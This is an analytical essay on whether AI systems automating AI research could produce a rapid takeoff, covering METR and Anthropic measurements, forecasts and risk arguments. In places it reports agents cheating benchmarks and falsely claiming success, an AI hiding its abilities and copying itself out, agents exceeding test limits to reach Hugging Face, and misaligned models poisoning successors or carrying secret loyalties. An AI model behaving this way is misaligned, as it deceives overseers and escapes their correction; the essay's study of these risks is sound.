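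Anthropic has a more impressive result from an experiment in which models work without human help. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

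Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much the original code can be improved. METR (2026) tested agents on code with far less room for improvement, taken from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 successive records have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

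METR first estimated what further progress costs when people do the work. It interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind recent records. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents starting from record number 78, with a budget of around $10,000 each, to find the "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people only below that amount.

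The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make gains, but these disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought he could have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the best models' changes, though he regarded most as routine adjustments. Agents tried several times to cheat with shortcuts that improved the score but would be useless in practice.

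A gain of 1.5 per cent is tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work behind the contest. METR's agents also used their chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have led to larger improvements.

This test may understate what AI contributes. METR measured agents working alone, whereas researchers normally use them as assistants, and it did not include the strongest models of summer 2026. Other agents may also have already made the easiest gains, since AI systems held four recent records by April 2026 (METR, 2026). Even so, the speedrun resembles a laboratory's work more closely than Anthropic's test does, because a laboratory's training code has also had years of expert attention. The contrast between 52 times and 1.5 per cent suggests that agents are excellent at finding easy improvements but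 much weaker once those are gone. A software intelligence explosion would require agents to keep finding improvements after that point.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, comes from a different kind of test. METR hired programmers and timed them on its tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, writing specialised chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours.

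Horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's figures for its own models rise from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it has too few tasks long enough for the system to fail at least half the time. It described Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

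METR's measurements extend only to about 16 hours, or two working days, but full automation of AI research would require AI to manage projects that last months. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, as Anthropic says it recently has, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month in a little over a year. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could manage months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Both projections go beyond the range METR has measured.

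Success half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised work. If a project requires success at ten such tasks in a row, AI completes it about once in a thousand attempts. It can do far better when a quick test reveals each failure and it can try again.

The past acceleration in capability is also not good evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before it, and Epoch AI reports a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. But both changes came before Claude Code, when AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that they roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If AI assistance sped up research in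 mid-2026, the index will show the effect only after laboratories finish the models they were developing at that time.

### Whether progress sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out from current data whether AI progress already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

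On their figures, the return to research is about 1. They put the last quantity, how much the ECI rises as algorithms become more efficient, at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. There is almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity, how much research effort increases with each ECI point, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the three quantities to multiply to 1. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent a point.

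With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If each ECI point adds about 15 per cent to research effort, the 4.5 points that come with a doubling also roughly double the effort, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. Above this threshold, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and below it each takes longer unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

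To estimate the figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5 times, and the next doubling takes about a third longer. AI would speed up research, but not enough to keep it accelerating without more people or chips.

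They say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It measures how much people produce, but research also depends on experiments. It also comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey, the estimate falls to between 2 and 4 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required research productivity to rise roughly tenfold, which is more than the eightfold rise in lines of code.

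### How firm the threshold is

The threshold is less certain than the comparison of 9 with 15 suggests, because the return of 1 depends on the chosen estimate of efficiency growth. The table shows the threshold for each published estimate, assuming that research inputs triple every year and the response of capability stays at 6.5.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
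|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9 per cent would already be enough. The gains in METR's survey would still fall short.

Research inputs are just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues leave the recent surge in computing power for AI coding out of their calculation. If this computing made up 10 per cent of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, the return would fall to about 0.76 and the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. But efficiency may also have improved faster over the same period, which would lower the threshold again. The estimate that efficiency improves threefold each year dates from 2024, before most of the surge.

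The 6.5 comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. To apply it to software, Cunningham and colleagues assume that making algorithms twice as efficient raises capability as much as doubling the compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption, because some algorithmic gains seem to depend on scale. If a gain in efficiency raised capability only half as much as the same gain in compute, the threshold would double to about 31 per cent.

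The most important uncertainty for the near future is whether the gain per point is rising, since the 9 per cent is an average. If researchers had become 1.5 times as productive over the first 12 points and reached four times over the last four, the average would be the same, but the gain would have risen from about 3 per cent a point to 28 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is probably rising. METR's respondents did not expect such a surge. They estimated that their work with AI was worth 1.3 times as much as it would have been without AI in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and they expected it to be worth 2.5 times as much in March 2027. That is a rise of about 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second.

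Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are likely approaching it. They cite this calibration, so their conclusion adds no independent support. In METR's note on the work, two members of Cunningham's team describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence suggests that the loop was probably not sustaining itself in mid-2026, and nobody could say how close it was to doing so.

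Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to research productivity. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would have to detect a difference of about 15 per cent, which would be difficult given that the interval for returning developers in METR's follow-up was 47 percentage points wide. If they were five points apart, research productivity should double if each point adds about 15 per cent, the threshold, and rise by about half if each adds 9 per cent. The laboratory would have to measure research results, because counting lines of code would repeat the earlier mistake. It would also have to persuade researchers to use the weaker model for months, and METR has found it hard to get developers to give up AI even for a single task.

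## Where the slow-takeoff and fast-takeoff camps now agree

In the essay that he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, Christiano wrote that the two camps disagree mainly about what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, not afterwards. Automated AI research falls within the disputed period, because it would begin with systems weaker than superintelligence and might end with one. Yet the camps largely agree that AI progress is likely to become several times faster once AI can do all or nearly all AI research, or at least that there is a serious chance of this. Their agreement does not cover when AI research will be automated or how long the faster progress would last.

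### What each side expects after automation

Davidson has held this view since at least 2023, when his best guess, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, was that AI would go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in one to twelve months. His 2025 simulation with Houlden gives a more cautious estimate, a 57 per cent chance that three years of progress would fit into one. Christiano's 2021 forecast, in which research speeds up at shorter and shorter intervals, implies the same view.

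In the same debate, Yudkowsky described his own version, which he stressed was only one possible path. He imagined an AI inside DeepMind that tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The company sets the next generation to work on improving itself, likes the results and gives it ten times as much computing power. The improved AI works out that it should hide its abilities, secretly builds a version of itself elsewhere on the internet and reaches superintelligence there. Until the AI starts hiding its abilities, his scenario describes automated research inside a laboratory.

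Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project stand between the two camps. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years for that interval and roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. Kokotajlo, writing about the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, said he trusted its forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when automation would arrive, because researchers understand intelligence explosions poorly.

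This agreement can look stronger than it is because people pay so much attention to the fastest scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that slower takeoffs are plausible but feel less pressing, because people could still address them later. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, made a related point about priorities when he told 80,000 Hours that he thinks safety researchers have concentrated too much on overly optimistic scenarios, when much of the risk lies in pessimistic ones. His estimate that six years' worth of progress would take AI far beyond the best human experts concerns how far a takeoff could go, not how likely it is.

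Writers who expect AI to automate AI research are still unsure what will follow. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reluctantly concludes that AI will take over the work from end to end, and expects a future that is nearly impossible to forecast. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, thinks people should now argue about how automation will happen, not whether it will, but he is unsure how much it will matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that a leading laboratory makes its algorithms about four times as efficient every year. Starting from that estimate, Ball thinks ten times as many researchers would be unlikely to make the gain ten times as large, and might only double it or increase it by a fifth.

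### What still divides the camps

One disagreement is about whether a new design could bring a jump in capability, as Yudkowsky thought. Davidson's models leave out such a jump. Automation makes this disagreement harder to separate from the shared claim. Ball imagines a laboratory in which 800 of 1,000 researchers look for efficiency gains and 200 look for new paradigms. Models of a smooth software explosion describe the work of the 800. If AI also speeds up the 200, they could find the kind of design Yudkowsky had in mind sooner. A gradualist could therefore think a jump unlikely before automation begins but expect one afterward.

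The camps also expect different amounts of warning. Christiano thought that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, the world would already be in upheaval and people would probably be alarmed. Yudkowsky answered that people had been alarmed about Covid too, yet regulators had kept to their usual pace and nobody had rushed to build more vaccine factories.

Rapid automation of research favours Yudkowsky on whether the economy would give warning of a takeoff. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it doubles within one. If output doubled during 2030, the four-year doubling would have to have begun by the start of 2026, with growth averaging about 19 per cent a year instead of about 3. The world could still pass the test if superintelligence came first and the physical economy took several more years to catch up. Ball adds that most of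 the public might not notice even a dramatic acceleration at first, because AI already improves faster than most people can follow and the work happens inside companies.

Warnings help only if people interpret them correctly. Gradualists hope that faults will appear in weaker systems while developers can still fix them. Yudkowsky expected a moderately capable AI to learn to avoid whatever its operators would detect as bad, and the operators to congratulate themselves on its good behaviour. *AI 2027* takes a middle position. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the better of the two endings, the committee votes to slow down, but the developers have only a few months to make the AI safe and can't be sure they have succeeded. Lifland said he and his co-authors tried for some time to write a good ending that depended less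 on luck, but found it very hard to come up with realistic geopolitical assumptions that gave the developers enough time.

Estimates differ most on how long the acceleration would last. Erdil and Barnett, both formerly of Epoch AI, expect at most about one year's worth of progress, while Davidson and Houlden allow for up to 16 years' worth. The acceleration might not continue at all if Epoch AI's researchers are right about the effect of a fixed stock of chips.

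The AI Futures Project has moved slightly towards the sceptics. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time needed to train each new model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, then adjusted the results by hand. In a quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months for AI to go from automated coding to matching top experts at virtually everything, in case research contains slow steps nobody has thought of. In three-quarters of them, he capped the same interval at two, five or ten years, because AI would also speed up chip design and production. These adjustments make both very short and very long takeoffs less likely, but their sizes are guesses.

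### What AI researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, put similar questions to a wider group. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. Participants were asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, whether companies would release systems capable of such research, and what the risks were.

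Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 both named the risk and had these doubts. The two views are compatible because faster progress could leave regulators and researchers behind without becoming explosive. Seventeen participants worried about that kind of lag.

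Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between generating research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected generating ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

The main split was between companies and universities. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Company researchers cited the rapid progress they had seen and objections that had proved wrong. Academics described a sceptical culture, shaped by decades of broken promises, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. Participants also said that believers tend to leave universities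 for companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Either group's views could therefore reflect its surroundings as much as its evidence.

The 25 people interviewed don't represent the whole profession. Six out of seven people invited did not take part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that goes beyond human comprehension. Chan and colleagues' definition, years of progress compressed into months, is much easier to meet, so some of the 16 doubters might accept the weaker claim on which the two camps agree.

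In Field and colleagues' study, more participants expected advanced research systems to be kept internal than to be released publicly, which would give outsiders less warning. The paper gives two different counts. In the summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve these systems for internal use. In the main analysis, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release.

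### AI as a normal technology

The most developed dissent is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a separate, superintelligent species. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

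Narayanan updated the argument in a keynote to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. The history of electricity can't show whether such a discontinuity will occur, so he gave a separate argument about self-improvement.

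Narayanan thinks people confuse four achievements, none of which implies the others: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A company might claim recursive self-improvement because an AI had tried many small changes to a model and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be a much greater achievement. He expects AI to do best where a computer can check the answer. Near-term self-improvement might therefore make AI much faster and more efficient, but he doubts it would make AI creative.

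This is a larger concession than it may seem, because most models of a software intelligence explosion measure efficiency. The remaining dispute is whether more efficient systems would also become better researchers. Narayanan argues that people build new ideas from a few very compact concepts and keep refining those concepts while they work on a problem, which present AI systems can't do. He calls these claims hypotheses that need testing. A partial reply is that laboratories can test an idea in AI research by training a model with it, so AI could learn from the results even if nobody can measure creativity directly. This reply is weaker for ideas that take months to test.

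His evidence on the economy is stronger. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity, and clinical trials often take 10 to 15. His team found that while AI agents became far more accurate over roughly two years, their reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds consistently at the same task, improved by only five or ten percentage points. But Yudkowsky also expected slow economic change before a sudden takeoff, so this evidence doesn't favour either view.

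On superintelligence, Narayanan argues that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit what people can do in most tasks. AI is one of those tools, so people who use it could stay ahead of AI acting alone. This may hold for the quality of work but is harder to defend for speed. If an AI works 100 times as fast as the person who has to approve each step, removing that person brings a large advantage. Narayanan answers that society should refuse to hand over control in this way, and that keeping control will take hard political work. This is a recommendation, and it could be right even if his prediction is wrong.

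### When automation might arrive

The two camps agree about what would follow the automation of AI research, but forecasts of when AI will reach that or similar milestones differ by decades. Several of the dates in the table are for full automation of coding, which comes before full automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project defines full automation of coding as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

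| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI academics, 2023 | Human-level AI, on two definitions | 2047 or 2116 (medians) |
| Davidson's 2023 model, original inputs | Human-level AI | About 2040 |
| Davidson's 2023 model, newer data | Human-level AI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Lifland on AXRP | Full automation of coding | 2032 (median) |
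| Lifland on AXRP | Superintelligence | 2036 (median) |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Full automation of coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

The first three rows come from the AI Futures Project's account of earlier forecasts, and Kokotajlo's date comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Three months earlier, his median was late 2029. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount in that update, and the dates he gave AXRP seem to predate the change.

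Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median length of takeoff. Lifland's medians for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything were about three years apart, yet his median for the interval itself was about 1.25 years. This happens when some of the possible delays are very long. Suppose automated coding is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2050, and the next milestone comes one year later in two cases out of three and ten years later in the third. The median dates are then 2032 and 2038, six years apart, although the median interval is one year.

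In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a new way to estimate when AI will fully automate coding. The method starts from "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in spring 2028.

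The result depends more on the doubling time than on the present uplift. If the present uplift were only 1.04, the low end of what METR's follow-up trial found, the date would be about two years later, nearly the same delay as a doubling time of ten months would cause. The doubling time is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which suggests a doubling time of two months, or about three and a half months after correcting for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

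He also tried extrapolating revenue and METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave nearly the same date. He counts this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a weak one because he guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views. A comparison with *AI 2027* gives a similar date. The group estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and at 75 per cent of that pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. These August forecasts all assume that only technical difficulty slows progress, so a pause or a new regulation could delay automation without proving them wrong.

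### Why the camps agree

The two camps partly agreed from the beginning, but this was hard to see because of the vocabulary. Christiano's "slow" takeoff always included explosive growth, and Davidson came to regard "slow takeoff" as a misnomer. He measures the length of takeoff in years instead. By that measure, a gradualist who expects superintelligence within a year of human-level AI is closer to Yudkowsky than to someone who expects it to take decades.

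The forecasts also share models and people. The AI Futures Project developed its own model partly in response to Davidson's, and its forecasters take account of each other's estimates and Greenblatt's. Agreement among these forecasts is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones would be.

New evidence has mainly changed forecasts of when automation will happen. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed in 2023, and this alone made his model's date for human-level AI roughly a decade earlier. AI also now does much of the coding at leading laboratories, which makes automated research seem more plausible than it did when Christiano and Yudkowsky debated. Forecasts of takeoff speed, which nobody can yet check against observations, have changed mostly because forecasters revised their models.

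## Which classical premises automated research restores

If premises A to E of the automated-research argument are all true, AI will do nearly all AI research, and progress will continue until AI is far past human ability. This restores the first premise of the classical argument, that AI passes the human level, at least for AI research. It also restores half of the second premise, that AI passes that level quickly or abruptly. AI would pass it quickly, but premises A to E don't imply that it would do so abruptly.

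The takeoff that automated research makes plausible again is slower than in the quickest classical scenarios, because the need to train new models would probably rule out a takeoff of days or weeks. A takeoff of about a year could still outpace the rules meant to govern it. Most proposals for regulating AI rely on hardware, for example by requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set number of calculations. If the limit is 10^26 and software becomes 100 times as efficient, a laboratory can train an equally capable model with 10^24, and the rule no longer covers it. Forethought concludes that regulators would have to follow companies' research and test their most powerful internal systems.

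### Less time to find and fix faults

The fifth classical premise is that nobody can correct an AI's goals once they are wrong. Gradualists doubted this because they expected faults to show up first in weaker systems. Fast progress weakens their argument even if every improvement is continuous.

Ord expects the feedback loop to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, because AI can accelerate the development of new capabilities more than it can accelerate a company's deliberations or society's response. Suppose that correcting a fault takes 60 days of research and 30 days of waiting for user reports and managers' decisions. At the old pace, the company makes 90 days of progress on capability in that time. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the research takes 6 days but the waiting still takes 30. The company corrects the fault in 36 days instead of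 90, but capability advances four times as far in that time, by the equivalent of 360 days at the old pace.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar mismatch outside the laboratory. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. They are more hopeful about computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly digital, although slow organisations could still hold defenders back.

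Larger steps between models would also give people less experience with intermediate systems, as if ChatGPT had followed GPT-2 with no GPT-3 in between. A company could still find some faults by saving and testing intermediate versions. But it could not fit years of public use into a few weeks, and some faults appear only when many people use a system for purposes its makers had not considered.

Chan and colleagues warn that as people leave the research process, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. Expertise fades over years, so in a one-year takeoff the amount of work to check would probably matter more than the loss of expertise. If 2,000 people oversee 20 million automated researchers, each person is responsible for the output of 10,000. Anthropic expects people to move from doing research to overseeing and verifying it. That would give them more time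 for checking, but not 10,000 times more.

They would therefore have to use AI to check AI. Chan and colleagues say that doing this reliably is an unsolved problem, and that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. As evidence that oversight can already fail, they cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits of an internal test and gained unauthorised access to another company, Hugging Face.

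### Successors built by a faulty system

A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could do lasting damage if it helps build the next one. It might write the training data, the code that scores the new model's answers and the tests that decide whether the model is safe. By altering any of these, it could pass its goals to its successor, which could do the same in turn. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones this way. Anthropic describes a version without sabotage, in which the rare misbehaviour of present models becomes more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors.

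In the classical argument, a system resists correction to protect its goals. In automated research, the laboratory replaces the system every few months, but the new system could have the same goals.

Inheritance matters because faults can accumulate from one model to the next. In an invented example, each new model has a 5 per cent chance of developing a serious hidden fault. If faults disappear when the laboratory replaces a model, the risk at any time is 5 per cent. If models always pass their faults on, the chance that the tenth model has one is about 40 per cent. If auditors remove an inherited fault half the time, the risk levels off at just under 10 per cent. So even an unreliable audit is very valuable, provided that the faulty system cannot influence it.

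Forethought wants companies to have protections ready before they automate research. It suggests they commit not to exceed some pace of software progress, such as five times the recent rate, unless they have strong security, internal monitoring to stop a misaligned AI from "poisoning" later development, and outside approval of the most important decisions.

### What a four-month lead becomes

The third classical premise is that one system or project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Two laboratories might progress at the same pace, with one four months ahead. If the leader then automates its research and becomes ten times as fast, the follower, still at the old pace, will take four months to reach the point at which the leader automated. By then the leader's lead will have grown from four months to 40, measured at the old pace.

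If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a four-month lead means about 2.2 times as much effective compute, and a rival with twice as many chips could almost cancel it. A 40-month lead means about 2,200 times as much, a gap that a rival could not close with more chips.

If the follower automates four months after the leader and also becomes ten times as fast, it stops falling further behind but is still four months late. Four months now contain 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap narrows if the leader slows down, perhaps because it is running out of software improvements. The follower can also limit the gap by speeding up before its own research would allow, for instance by buying access to the leader's systems. The table shows how much this would help over the first four months.

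| Follower's speed, compared with the old pace | Gap after four months, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| The same | 40 |
| 3 times | 32 |
| 5 times | 24 |
| 8 times | 12 |
| 10 times | 4 |

The follower has to be nearly as fast as the leader, and nearly as soon, to prevent a large gap.

Leaks could do more to narrow the lead. A rival that stole the leader's newest software every month would never be behind by more than ten months of progress at the old pace, although it would also need enough chips to use what it stole. Strong security keeps dangerous systems away from thieves, but it also protects the lead that could let one company or state dominate the others.

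Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread capability legally. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed models by about four months. If that lag stayed the same while the leader became ten times as fast, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. The lag would have to shrink to about 12 days to keep the capability gap at its current size. It might grow instead, because developers of open models would have less to learn from if the leading companies kept their best systems internal. Open models would still spread powerful AI widely, but they would do little to limit the leader's advantage.

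To gain dominance from a large gap in capability, the leader would have to turn its software into power before others caught up, and four months is a short time to build weapons or factories. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that rivals who foresee this might take or threaten pre-emptive action, which a nuclear-armed rival could do without advanced AI. They also note that progress could favour defence in some fields. Automated research makes the third premise considerably more plausible than it was under gradual progress, but the step from a software lead to dominance needs a separate argument.

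### Power for the people in control

The classical argument was mainly about an AI that dominates everyone, but the people who control the AI could gain the advantage instead. This danger does not depend on the fourth classical premise, that the AI's goals are likely to be wrong, and it could be worse if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. AI that did their jobs would remove this check. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup, and it could happen even in an established democracy. They might have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them, or exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking or weapons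 development. AI systems could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

Automated research would make secret loyalties easier to spread. A person who could secretly instruct the AI that builds the next model could hide a loyalty in every later model, by the same route a misaligned system could use. Fewer employees would be involved, so fewer could object or alert the public.

The leaders of an AI company would still face a state that can send police to its data centres. This is a good reply to concerns about the company, but a weak one if the plotter is the head of that state. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to obey the law, publishing key information about how they should behave, and giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help expose abuses. Such measures could work, but they take years to establish, and wider access to powerful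 systems also makes those systems easier to misuse. A coup also requires a smaller advantage than the takeover in the classical argument, because the plotters only have to overcome opposition in their own country.

### Automating safety research as well

The best reply to the concern about lost time is that AI would speed up safety research too. If capabilities and safety research both became ten times as fast, each step in capability would have as much safety research behind it as now. Safety research might even speed up more than capabilities research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them.

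Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. It measured progress against the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

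In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task that covered ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce it by retraining a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could then see how the other agents' methods had done and try again, for up to 48 hours.

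A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent on a test scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that didn't improve the result on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

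The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent.

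Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. Even so, an agent costs far less to run, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

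Another of their tests is closer to what a takeoff would require, because a weaker model had to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The same audit had guided the search, so the 65 per cent may be too high. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, and a rapid takeoff could produce a gap that large between one model and the next.

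### Whether anyone can check the results

Capability researchers can simply test whether a new model performs better. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that safety research often has no equivalent test. Safety researchers need to know whether a powerful system will misbehave when it could do serious harm, but nobody can safely find out by trying. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

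Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI to make this harder even if it never tries to sabotage the research. If developers train AI on human approval, it will learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining errors will be those people are least likely to notice. Current models already misrepresent their work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they may be harder to catch when the task is to judge whether a new system is safe.

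Combining the evidence is also a problem, because many studies by copies of the same AI may share an assumption. Suppose a new system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and it passes ten studies. A safe system would always pass, while a dangerous one would have an even chance of passing each study. If the studies are independent, the remaining chance that the system is dangerous is about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would let even a dangerous system pass every time, the remaining risk is about 9 per cent, and further studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

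The difference between the two kinds of research is not absolute. Chen and colleagues' ten faults show that some safety problems have good tests, and choosing a direction for capability research also takes judgement. But a bad idea in safety research can produce a model that seems safe until it causes harm, whereas bad ideas in capability research usually lead to a disappointing model.

Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only when an AI works alone for days. Their agents could train and test a model in well under an hour, but if each test took three days, an agent could revise its method only about twice a week.

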